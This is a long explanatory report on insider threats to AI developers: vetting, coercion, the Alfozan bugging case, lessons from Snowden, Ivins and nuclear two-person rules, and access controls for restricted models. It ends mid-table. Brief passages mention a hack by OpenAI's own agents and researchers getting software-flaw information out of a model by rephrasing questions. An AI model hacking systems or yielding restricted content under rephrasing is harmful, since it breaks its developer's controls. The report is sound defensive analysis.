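A state or rival that cannot get a restricted model through a false account can try to place somebody on the developer's staff, or bribe or threaten an existing employee. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it expected to go on being "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

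An employer can check people before it hires them and watch them afterwards. Checks before hiring are fairly good at finding false applicants, but they do little about bribes and threats, which usually come later.

### What a background check covers

In a commercial background check, a screening company compares an applicant's claims with records. It usually confirms the person's name and past addresses, searches criminal records in places they have lived, and contacts universities and former employers. For some jobs it also looks at credit history. US law requires the applicant's written consent. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, generally stops screening companies from reporting convictions more than seven years old.

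A background check finds people who lie about their past and people with recent convictions, but a spy with a real degree and no criminal record passes. The check is also weaker for someone who has spent most of their life abroad, because the screening company may not be able to get their records. That doesn't make the person more suspicious than anyone else.

A US government security clearance, or permission to see classified information, involves a much deeper investigation. The applicant fills in a long form about homes, jobs, debts, drug use, relatives abroad and foreign contacts, and lying on it is a crime. For the highest clearances, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and colleagues. Officials weigh the results against 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as financial problems, foreign influence and outside activities.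 Some agencies add a lie-detector test, which federal law bars most private employers from using.

The government looks for past dishonesty and for ways somebody could pressure the applicant. It can also search intelligence files that screening companies never see.

An AI company can't order security clearances for its staff. A government agency has to sponsor each person for work that needs classified information, and with rare exceptions the person must be a US citizen. An engineer who works on a restricted model but never touches classified material can't get a clearance.

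Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government for *AI Security Priorities*, which recommends personnel vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities. It also recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which could help a company that is about to hire someone the government already suspects. But vetting is not among the ten priorities that the experts rated most important. That list includes confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights, which protect a model whether or not the staff are honest.

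### What happens after hiring

A check at hiring soon goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 new employees is hostile on the first day, and that one in 10,000 turns hostile each year after that. A company with 10,000 employees who have all been there for four years would have about five hostile employees, only one of whom was hostile when hired. A hiring check that caught 80% of hostile applicants would reduce the total from about 5 to 4.2.

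The US government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years. It now uses continuous evaluation, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to problems such as a new arrest or a large unexplained debt. A private employer cannot see most of these records, but it can repeat its background checks with employees' consent and ask employees each year about outside jobs and investments.

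Larger companies also have insider-risk teams, which combine information from security logs, managers and the personnel department. An engineer may open files unrelated to her work out of curiosity, or copy a lot of data to make a backup. If she does both in the week she resigns, the team has a reason to talk to her.

Google had monitoring of this kind and still missed Linwei Ding, whom the Justice Department accused of secretly working for companies based in China while he copied Google's files. Asking him about outside jobs would not have helped, since he lied when an investigator asked. A search of foreign company registers might have found the firm he had founded.

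AI companies have begun to hire people who did this work for governments. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to look for threats among its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. These people should know how foreign intelligence services approach their targets, but hiring them doesn't show that the companies' monitoring works.

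The companies are also dividing up their buildings. OpenAI has turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate areas for public and private meetings. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the company develops its most advanced AI. These restrictions limit what an employee who turns hostile, for whatever reason, can overhear.

### Applicants under false identities

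The best-documented false applicants work for North Korea. They apply for remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities, often while living in China or Russia. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it switched on at home. The worker controls it from abroad, so they seem to be logging in from the United States.

Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The workers mainly earn wages for the North Korean government, but some have stolen data and demanded money for its return.

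In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired such a worker for its internal AI team. He passed four video interviews, a reference check and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. His photograph was a stock image altered with AI. He began loading malware as soon as the laptop arrived, and KnowBe4's security staff cut off the machine about 25 minutes after the first alert.

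The background check correctly showed that an American with that name had a clean record. It did not establish whether the man on the video call was that American, but other checks can.

| Check | What it can expose | How an impostor might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Search of records under the applicant's name | An invented person or career | Use a real person's identity |
| Photo ID compared with a live video | A face that doesn't match the document | Forge the document or alter the video |
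| Calling referees through their employer's switchboard | Invented referees | Recruit a real employee as a referee |
| Meeting the applicant in person | Someone who is abroad, or who sent a stand-in to the interview | Send the same stand-in each time |
| Handing over the laptop in person | A laptop farm | Have an accomplice collect it |
| Monitoring how staff use the laptop | Remote-control software and odd sign-in locations | Use hardware that hides the remote control |

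The switchboard call takes little effort and would have exposed the false reference that prosecutors say Ding gave himself. Meeting people in person is probably the most useful check, because an impostor abroad would have to find a convincing stand-in who would also turn up for work.

An AI company whose engineers come to the office every day is therefore hard to infiltrate under a false identity. Its vendors are easier to infiltrate because they may hire many remote contractors they never meet. None of these checks stops an agent who applies under his own name with a real degree, which is how a competent intelligence service would probably place an engineer at a leading developer.

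### Bribery and coercion

Clearance investigators look closely at finances because an employee in debt is easier to bribe. A briber usually starts by asking for something harmless. A friendly consultant might pay $500 for a market report, then more for a slightly more sensitive one. By the time he asks for something confidential, the employee has already broken her employer's rules, and he can threaten to report her.

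Threats against family are harder to deal with, because a government can question or arrest an employee's parents, or stop them from travelling, and the employer can do very little about it. Immigration status gives a coercer another threat. An engineer on an employer-sponsored H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or secure another right to stay. If a coercer exposed a small breach, she could lose her job and have to leave the country. Pressure can also be physical. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir.

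In the earlier example of a threatened employee, refusing had an expected cost of $2.5 million and obeying $540,000. Suppose her employer helps move her parents somewhere safer, and this lowers her estimate of the chance of harm from one in two to one in ten. Refusing then has an expected cost of $500,000, slightly less than obeying. Support can change her decision where a larger penalty could not, although some governments won't let the parents leave.

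An employee who is being coerced has to be willing to tell somebody. A confidential reporting line works better if it reaches someone outside her management and if the company promises not to punish her for being a target. The promise should cover small breaches that she reports early, since a coercer will use those against her. The company can also pay for an immigration lawyer, or offer an emergency loan to an employee whose debts make her vulnerable.

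Before an employee travels somewhere she is more likely to be approached, the employer can brief her on how an approach usually begins, lend her a laptop with nothing sensitive on it, and suspend her access to the model until she returns. It can then ask her whether anything odd happened. Suspending access is the most reliable of these measures because she can truthfully say that she is unable to give anyone the model while she is away, and this doesn't depend on her judgement or courage.

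Threatening an employee achieves less if no employee can export the model's weights alone. One way to ensure this is to require two people to approve any export. This rule protects employees as well as the model, provided that would-be coercers know about it. It helps less against misuse through authorised access, because an employee whose job includes querying a restricted model can still be coerced into submitting someone else's queries.

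### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a thumb-sized circuit board and a microphone behind the television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September. The FBI arrested Alfozan and OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly one way to Saudi Arabia with his wife and baby son.

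Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. They say dozens are of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many involve what may be trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. If they are right, the recording began well before 28 September. Prosecutors also accuse him of using his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

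The engineer is suspected of a link to the Saudi state because of his contacts and travel plans. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The defence says the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and said the one-way ticket was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

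Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or with stealing trade secrets. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, at first kept him in jail as a flight risk and was troubled by a Saudi consulate's offer to pay his bond, whatever the amount. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, over prosecutors' objection that their investigation was not finished. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Tse remarked that there was "no spy story" under discussion at that point.

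Vince Chhabria, the judge who overturned Ding's espionage convictions, set the trial to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). OpenAI has found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data.

Even if a jury convicts Alfozan, the case will provide little evidence about OpenAI's hiring checks, because the alleged recording took place more than a year after he joined. Repeated checks might have raised questions about his role as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that also lists a Saudi prince as a partner. An insider-risk team would probably want to know about that role, but many engineers in San Francisco have a side interest in an investment firm, and it is not evidence of spying. Looking behind the television was a better safeguard because it can find a device planted by anyone, including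 a cleaner or a visitor.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the device. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had been complaining about operational security to senior managers and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with rivals (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026).

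The complaints were mostly about how much each employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so large and tangled that a thief might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but an AI agent can now search it for him. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

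OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store doesn't contain the model weights. It has also restricted access to some research documents. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, before OpenAI found the device.

The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI has since changed some of the practices they complained about. But OpenAI disputes the seriousness of the problem more than the existence of the shared store, and moving a quarter of its production engineers suggests that the problem is significant. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers also concluded from the arrest that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can reach.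 Such limits can slow work, however, and Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

### Nationality as a test

A June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order barred foreign nationals, reportedly including Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) does not confirm that employees were included, but their inclusion would fit the usual export rules, which also cover foreigners inside the United States. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later.

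The reported cause of the order had little to do with nationality. According to press accounts that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon found that they could get information about software flaws out of Fable by rephrasing a question, which a user of any nationality could do, and took this to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models would reveal the same things. The government had also blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute three months before the order, which makes it harder to treat the order as a considered judgement about foreign staff. Chris Wysopal, a security executive who signed a letter against the order, complained that "there's nothing open and public about how we are determining this".

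A better argument for considering nationality is that it affects risk. Some governments can compel their citizens to help, offer them a safe home after a theft, and reach their families. A state's planted agent also cannot easily change where he was born, though he may well have spent years preparing for an individual check.

Excluding people by nationality is still very imprecise. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, half of them foreign, and three of the researchers are spies, two of them foreign. Excluding every foreigner removes two spies and 498 innocent people. Screening everyone individually, with a check that catches only a third of spies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, finds one spy on average and flags about ten innocent people. Exclusion stops one more spy, but the laboratory loses nearly 490 more innocent researchers. These numbers are illustrative, but innocent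 people would vastly outnumber spies with any plausible numbers.

Those researchers would be hard to replace. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of those excluded would presumably take their knowledge to a rival, perhaps in the country the rule was meant to guard against.

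Screening by citizenship also misses some recruited employees. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees to look up information about users. One was a Saudi citizen who fled to Saudi Arabia when the company confronted him. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen. He received a luxury watch and $300,000, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American laboratories can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. In risk-based vetting, an employer considers how much damage someone in a given job could do and the person's circumstances, such as unexplained income or close relatives whom a hostile government could threaten, and responds in proportion. A researcher whose parents live under such a government might work on most projects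 but not have access to the model weights.

This seems clearly better than a ban, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Relatives abroad and foreign income are much more common among foreigners and immigrants, so a careless employer could in effect end up screening by nationality. This approach also needs information that private companies often lack, which is one reason government help with vetting matters.

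American employers generally may not reject someone because of national origin. They also may not favor citizens over refugees or most permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. A company that stopped hiring people with Chinese surnames would break the law and give its Chinese-American staff good reason to distrust its security team. These employees are among those a foreign intelligence service is most likely to approach, and the company needs them to report any approach.

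### When the security rules fall on critics

Monitoring staff has drawbacks even when it works. If an insider-risk team wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 employees in a year, 50 innocent people face an investigation, perhaps without knowing why. The team's members can often read colleagues' messages and search histories, which makes them unusually powerful insiders, so somebody has to monitor them too. Employees who know the company records everything may also stop writing down their doubts about a model.

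The hardest cases involve employees who share information with outsiders because they are worried about safety. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct and called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

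The three researchers say the stated reasons were pretexts and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of a hack by OpenAI's own agents. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

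An outsider cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true. A company's staff may routinely ignore its written rules, with managers' knowledge, until somebody decides to enforce them. In that case, the researchers' complaint that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" would be fair even if they had broken a rule.

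OpenAI must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. A developer that made an exception for anyone who mentioned safety would give a planted agent an easy excuse. But an employee who works with outside evaluators has to discuss confidential matters with them, and in a message log, those discussions can look much like a leak. Clear written rules about what staff may share with which outside bodies would protect the secrets and the researchers, especially if someone outside the security team had to review a dismissal like this one.

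The fear that the three researchers describe would also weaken the defence against coercion. A foreign service might threaten an engineer until she hands over something small. She will be less likely to tell her employer if she has just watched colleagues abruptly lose their jobs over sensitive information, for reasons she doesn't understand.

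## What nuclear, biological and intelligence work shows about vetted insiders

The United States has spent decades vetting people who handle state secrets, nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, using powers that no AI company has. Some of those people still sold secrets, leaked them or, according to the FBI, mailed anthrax. Their cases show where strict vetting tends to fail, but not how often it fails.

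### Herbig's study of American spies

The fullest public record comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Most passed or tried to pass secrets to a foreign government, but the group also includes leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls.

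When they began, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance and 62 did not. The status of the other nine is unknown. Among the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice with access and ten used what they remembered from earlier access. Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submariner, wrote down from memory information that would have helped Russia track American submarines, and left it for people he thought were Russian agents but who worked for the FBI. A judge sentenced him to 30 years. Ending his access had not removed what he knew, and an AI company has the same problem when an engineer leaves and still remembers its algorithmic insights.

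The table groups the 209 by when they began and gives each person's main motive, as Herbig's coders judged it from published accounts.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Wish to please somebody | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
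| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Clearance investigators are evidently right to ask about money. At least 68 of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt before they began. But since 1990, loyalty to another country or cause has been the main motive almost as often as money.

Coercion was surprisingly rare in Herbig's study, but this offers little reassurance to an AI company with many foreign staff. Herbig studied only American citizens, and a government can most easily threaten people whose families live under its control. Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87, so an employer that looked only for approaches by foreign agents would miss most of the people in the study.

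### People who change after the check

Herbig does not count how many of the 209 meant to spy when they took their jobs. Drawing on PERSEREC's research, Lang (2022) reports in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* that all but one of more than 200 convicted spies appear to have entered government work without harmful intentions. The exception is Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba while working for Cuban intelligence.

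Lang's count looks slightly low. Herbig reports that Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez as a graduate student in 1983, years before she worked as a lawyer for several government agencies. Kendall Myers was already a Cuban agent when he moved from teaching on contract at the State Department to a job there with a clearance. Three in 200 would still be only 1.5%, but agents like these may be unusually hard to catch, since Myers and his wife spied for 30 years.

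Most of the others seem to have changed after they were hired. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a personal problem builds up over months, then a small event, such as one more bill from a divorce lawyer, pushes the person to act. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained recruits, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and blamed a costly divorce. The divorce came after he was hired, so no check at hiring could have found it. His answers on a routine lie-detector test raised suspicion in October 1995, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later, but he had already given Russia the names of all the trainees he had worked with.

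Repeated checks help only if they are frequent enough. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances every five years, and relied mainly on self-reporting in between. According to Lang, some convicted spies told researchers that they saw this gap as a five-year opportunity, and some planned to leave government before the next check.

Spies are also hard to predict because they are rare. More than 20 million people have held clearances since the Second World War, and about one in every 100,000 of them was a known spy. At the illustrative rates from the earlier screening example, a computer model would flag about 160 spies and 200,000 innocent people.

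### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the Justice Department later cleared, before it focused on Bruce Ivins, who had a security clearance and had long studied anthrax at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department formally concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone, but the case never went to trial.

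The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. It also cited the unusual number of nights he spent in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

The genetic link is weaker than it first appeared. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the tests were consistent with the flask as the source, but that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Someone would have had to take material from the flask and grow more spores from it, and other scientists had access to the flask. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The FBI has maintained that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation.

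A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which read Ivins's medical records with a judge's permission, concluded that he was already seriously disturbed when the Army hired him. If he was guilty, his case differs from those of employees who were sound when hired and changed later. The panel judged that the records would have disqualified him from a clearance and that the Army could have obtained them. But the panel knew the outcome of the FBI's investigation, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Most people with a mental illness never hurt anyone, and punishing staff for getting treatment will mainly discourage them from seeking it.

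A 2002 law required the FBI to screen everyone who works with listed germs and toxins, mainly for legal bars such as serious convictions. Ivins kept working at the institute for years after that. The Defense Department then set up a reliability programme for its own biological laboratories. Since 2013, any American laboratory that holds the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, has had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. It must also give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

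These later rules address the failure the panel described, in which the Army did not pursue information it could have obtained. It is much less certain that they catch attackers. In 2009, a federal advisory board on biosecurity had opposed a national reliability programme because it found too little evidence of benefit to justify the burden on research. Attacks by scientists are so rare that such evidence may never exist.

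### Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira

Edward Snowden maintained computers for the National Security Agency (NSA) as a contractor, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of its secrets. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he removed more than 1.5 million documents. He had passed a background investigation and several lie-detector tests, although he passed one in 2012 only on the second attempt, after an inconclusive result.

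The CIA, Snowden's former employer, knew more about him than the NSA did. One of his CIA supervisors recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in seven months. When Snowden applied for work at the NSA in 2009, its security staff searched a shared database and found nothing against him. The CIA added an entry to his record soon afterwards, but the database did not alert the NSA. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry. The investigator who reviewed his clearance the next year never spoke to his CIA supervisors, and the only character references were his mother and his girlfriend.

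Snowden began downloading files in bulk in July 2012, with tools that administrators had legitimate reasons to use. Several colleagues gave him their login details when he asked. Another administrator noticed how much data he was storing and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

The committee did not interview Snowden or speak directly to his NSA colleagues. Barton Gellman, a journalist who had published stories from the documents, called its summary "aggressively dishonest" in Common Dreams (2016). Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the bulk phone-records collection he had revealed. This dispute is largely about his character and motives, so it matters less for the history of his vetting, which the committee took mostly from the agencies' own records.

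Jack Teixeira's colleagues had much clearer warnings. He maintained networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod and shared top-secret material on Discord, a chat service. In the summer of 2022 somebody saw him reading intelligence he did not need for his job, and a month later he was copying some onto a Post-it note. Supervisors told him to shred his notes but did not alert the proper authorities, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

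The Air Force's inspector general found that members of the airman's unit knew of as many as four incidents. A few of them knew more and deliberately withheld details because they feared how security officials would respond, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing the material (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

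| | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The CIA eventually refused him access, but the NSA did not | Gave him access to far more than his job required |
| Secrecy agreement | Did not deter him, and he avoided arrest by going to Hong Kong and then Russia | Did not deter him, but helped prosecutors show he knew the rules |
| Colleagues | Some lent him login details; one questioned him and accepted his answer | Some saw warning signs, but nobody told the officials who could have cut off his access |

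Both men had technical jobs that let them open much material they did not need. Their clearances certified that they could be trusted with secrets of a certain grade, but the computer systems did too little to restrict them to the secrets their work required.

Colleagues often keep quiet for understandable reasons. Lang lists loyalty, fear of retaliation, reluctance to get somebody fired, and the belief that someone else will report the problem. He recommends a clear procedure that does not punish people and shows staff what happens after a report. Such a procedure might have helped in Teixeira's unit, where people expected an overreaction, but Snowden's colleagues would first have needed to recognise that something was wrong.

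### The two-person rule and reliability programmes

The US military does not let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorised people must be present, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn switches at the same moment to launch, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another centre must also give the command.

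If, for illustration, one officer in 10,000 were hostile and the military paired officers at random, both would be hostile in about one pair in 100 million. This protection disappears if hostile people can choose their partners. In 1984 two bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, arranged to be on duty together and shot her. The two-person rule also weakens when partners trust each other so much that they stop watching.

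The two-person rule is harder to apply to computer work, where an administrator may carry out hundreds of small actions a day. The NSA announced such a rule for some administrators after Snowden's disclosures. Three years later, the House Intelligence Committee still thought the intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent a repeat. A developer can more easily apply the rule to rare actions, such as exporting model weights.

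Human reliability programmes check whether somebody is still fit for a dangerous job. At the US Energy Department, which makes nuclear weapons, people in the most sensitive posts need a high-level clearance and then go through a yearly review by their supervisor, a medical and psychological assessment, and a security review. They also take random drug and alcohol tests. Managers can suspend a person's sensitive duties during a bereavement or a course of strong medication, for example, and restore them later.

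The Defense Department's reliability programme removed a few per cent of its members a year during the 1970s and 1980s, often for drink, drugs or poor performance. That rate is thousands of times the rate of known spies among people with clearances. Such programmes therefore mostly find people who are unwell or careless, who can also do great harm with a nuclear weapon. They have not reliably produced honest workplaces. In 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 missile officers, about half the launch crews at one base, for cheating on proficiency tests or for knowing about the cheating and saying nothing. All of them worked under the reliability programme.

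In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures like these because guides to good practice tend to leave them out. They warn managers against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, that somebody will act on warning signs, that insiders will not conspire, or that staff follow the security rules. They report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

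Leonid Smirnov had worked for decades at a Russian nuclear plant when, in 1992, he began taking home small amounts of highly enriched uranium. He kept each theft within the losses that the plant's accounts allowed for, and took about 1.5 kilograms in a few months. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen batteries. Linwei Ding's uploads escaped Google's notice in much the same way, because each was small compared with normal traffic.

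Managers also find it hard to suspect people they like. A speaker in *Insider Threats Panel* (2017) observed that diamond mines and casinos expect their staff to steal, whereas high-security organisations often have a strong sense of loyalty. An AI company whose staff believe in its mission is probably more like a high-security organisation, and its staff may find it insulting to plan for theft by a colleague. It also can't easily learn from others' mistakes. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents but had no comparable system for security failures. AI companies seem to be in a similar position, since no rival had matched Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors.

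### How far the comparison holds

The number of known spies is not enough to calculate how often vetting fails. A researcher would also need to know how many hostile people the checks turned away, how many never applied because of the checks, and how many passed and remain undetected. Suppose only ten hostile applicants passed and all were later caught. The public would know of ten spies whether the checks had stopped ten others, and so missed half of the hostile applicants, or stopped 990 and missed 1%.

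Successful vetting is only occasionally visible, because an applicant who gives up after reading the clearance form leaves no trace. In one visible case, Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, an American graduate living in China, $70,000 to seek a government job with access to secrets. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice and then applied to the CIA, where he lied about his contacts and travel. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any classified documents. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably detected his deception well before his final interviews.

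The rate of one known spy in 100,000 is an equally poor guide to AI companies. At that rate, we would expect 0.05 spies in a firm with 5,000 employees, or one spy for every 20 such firms. But the rate leaves out undetected spies and includes millions of people whose secrets no foreign state particularly wanted. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so states can concentrate on those companies.

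A small team also has an advantage, because managers can know 50 people fairly well. Rapid turnover reduces some of that advantage, since a reliability programme depends on supervisors noticing when someone behaves out of character, and a manager who met an engineer four months ago knows little about how that engineer normally behaves. AI researchers also change employers often, publish papers and discuss ideas with friends at rival companies, so contacts that would alarm a nuclear security officer are an ordinary part of their job.

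Private employers also have much weaker powers, especially over a partner's staff. US disability law generally lets employers require a medical examination of current staff only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business, which would make yearly psychological assessments for a whole research team hard to defend. A company can dismiss an engineer who takes its secrets, but labelling a document "top secret" does not make taking it a crime.

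## Tying access to a person, a device and a task

Edward Snowden used colleagues' logins, and Jack Teixeira read intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. A developer can make both harder, without judging anyone's character, by checking who sent each request to a restricted model, from which machine and for which project. These checks stop most thieves but do much less to stop an approved user who turns hostile, so the developer also has to monitor what people do after they log in.

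### One request, step by step

Dana is the invented bank engineer who lent her login to her friend Tom. For her ordinary work, she wants a restricted model to show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's payment software. A well-protected service could make six checks before she gets an answer. The sequence combines common security practices and is not any one developer's published design.

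Dana first logs in with a hardware key. When she registered it, the key created two linked numbers for that website, a private one that never leaves the key and a public one that the website stores. At each login, the website sends a new random number, and her browser adds the address of the site she is visiting. When she touches the key, it uses the private number to sign both, and the website checks the signature with the public number. If a phishing email sends her to a fake site, the real site will reject the signature because it covers the wrong address.

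A thief therefore needs the key itself, and usually its PIN. But Tom can get both from Dana. A malicious, coerced or planted insider also passes this check, because they are authorized to use the key.

The second check is on the device. The bank can store a digital certificate in the security chip of each work laptop and set the login system to reject any machine without one. Tom would then need Dana's laptop as well as her key, and she would find a missing laptop harder to explain. A coercer could not use her login from his own office, so he would have to make her type the questions or take control of her machine. Remote control can get round this check. North Korean workers used laptop farms to control genuine company laptops from abroad.

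After login, the service issues a token, a temporary pass that goes with every request so that Dana does not have to keep touching her security key. Malware can copy a token, so it should expire quickly. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were able to use one stolen AI key for about three weeks because an ordinary API key usually works until somebody cancels it. With tokens that last an hour, they would have needed about 500. But a thief who controls the machine that requests the tokens can keep collecting new ones. Each token should also belong to one person. If 25 engineers share a key, an investigator starts with 25 suspects, and cancelling the key stops all of them from working.

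Fourth, the service can accept requests only from the bank's own network. A thief who copies Dana's token can't then use it from home, though malware inside the bank still can.

The fifth check is whether Dana's project allows this model and this work. Security staff call this least privilege: each user gets only the access their current job requires, and only while that job lasts. Developers already apply it to models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a handful of partners access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, Fortune (2026) reports. The developer has to enforce such limits on the servers that run the model. Anthropic's labelling contractors got past their limits with an API key taken from the platform they worked on.

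Tying a conversation to a task is harder. The bank can restrict the model's tools to a test copy of its payment system, so Tom could not use them against a hospital. But he could still ask the model for attack code, copy it and run it himself.

Finally, classifiers check the request and the answer. They work the same way whoever is asking, so they can stop an insider as well as a thief. But Dana has restricted access because the ordinary classifiers would block her work, so the ones on her account have to let a lot through. They can still be strict about requests unrelated to her work, since a bank's penetration tester doesn't need help with pathogens, for example.

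| Check | Thief with a stolen credential | Malicious, coerced or planted insider |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Stops most password theft and phishing | No effect |
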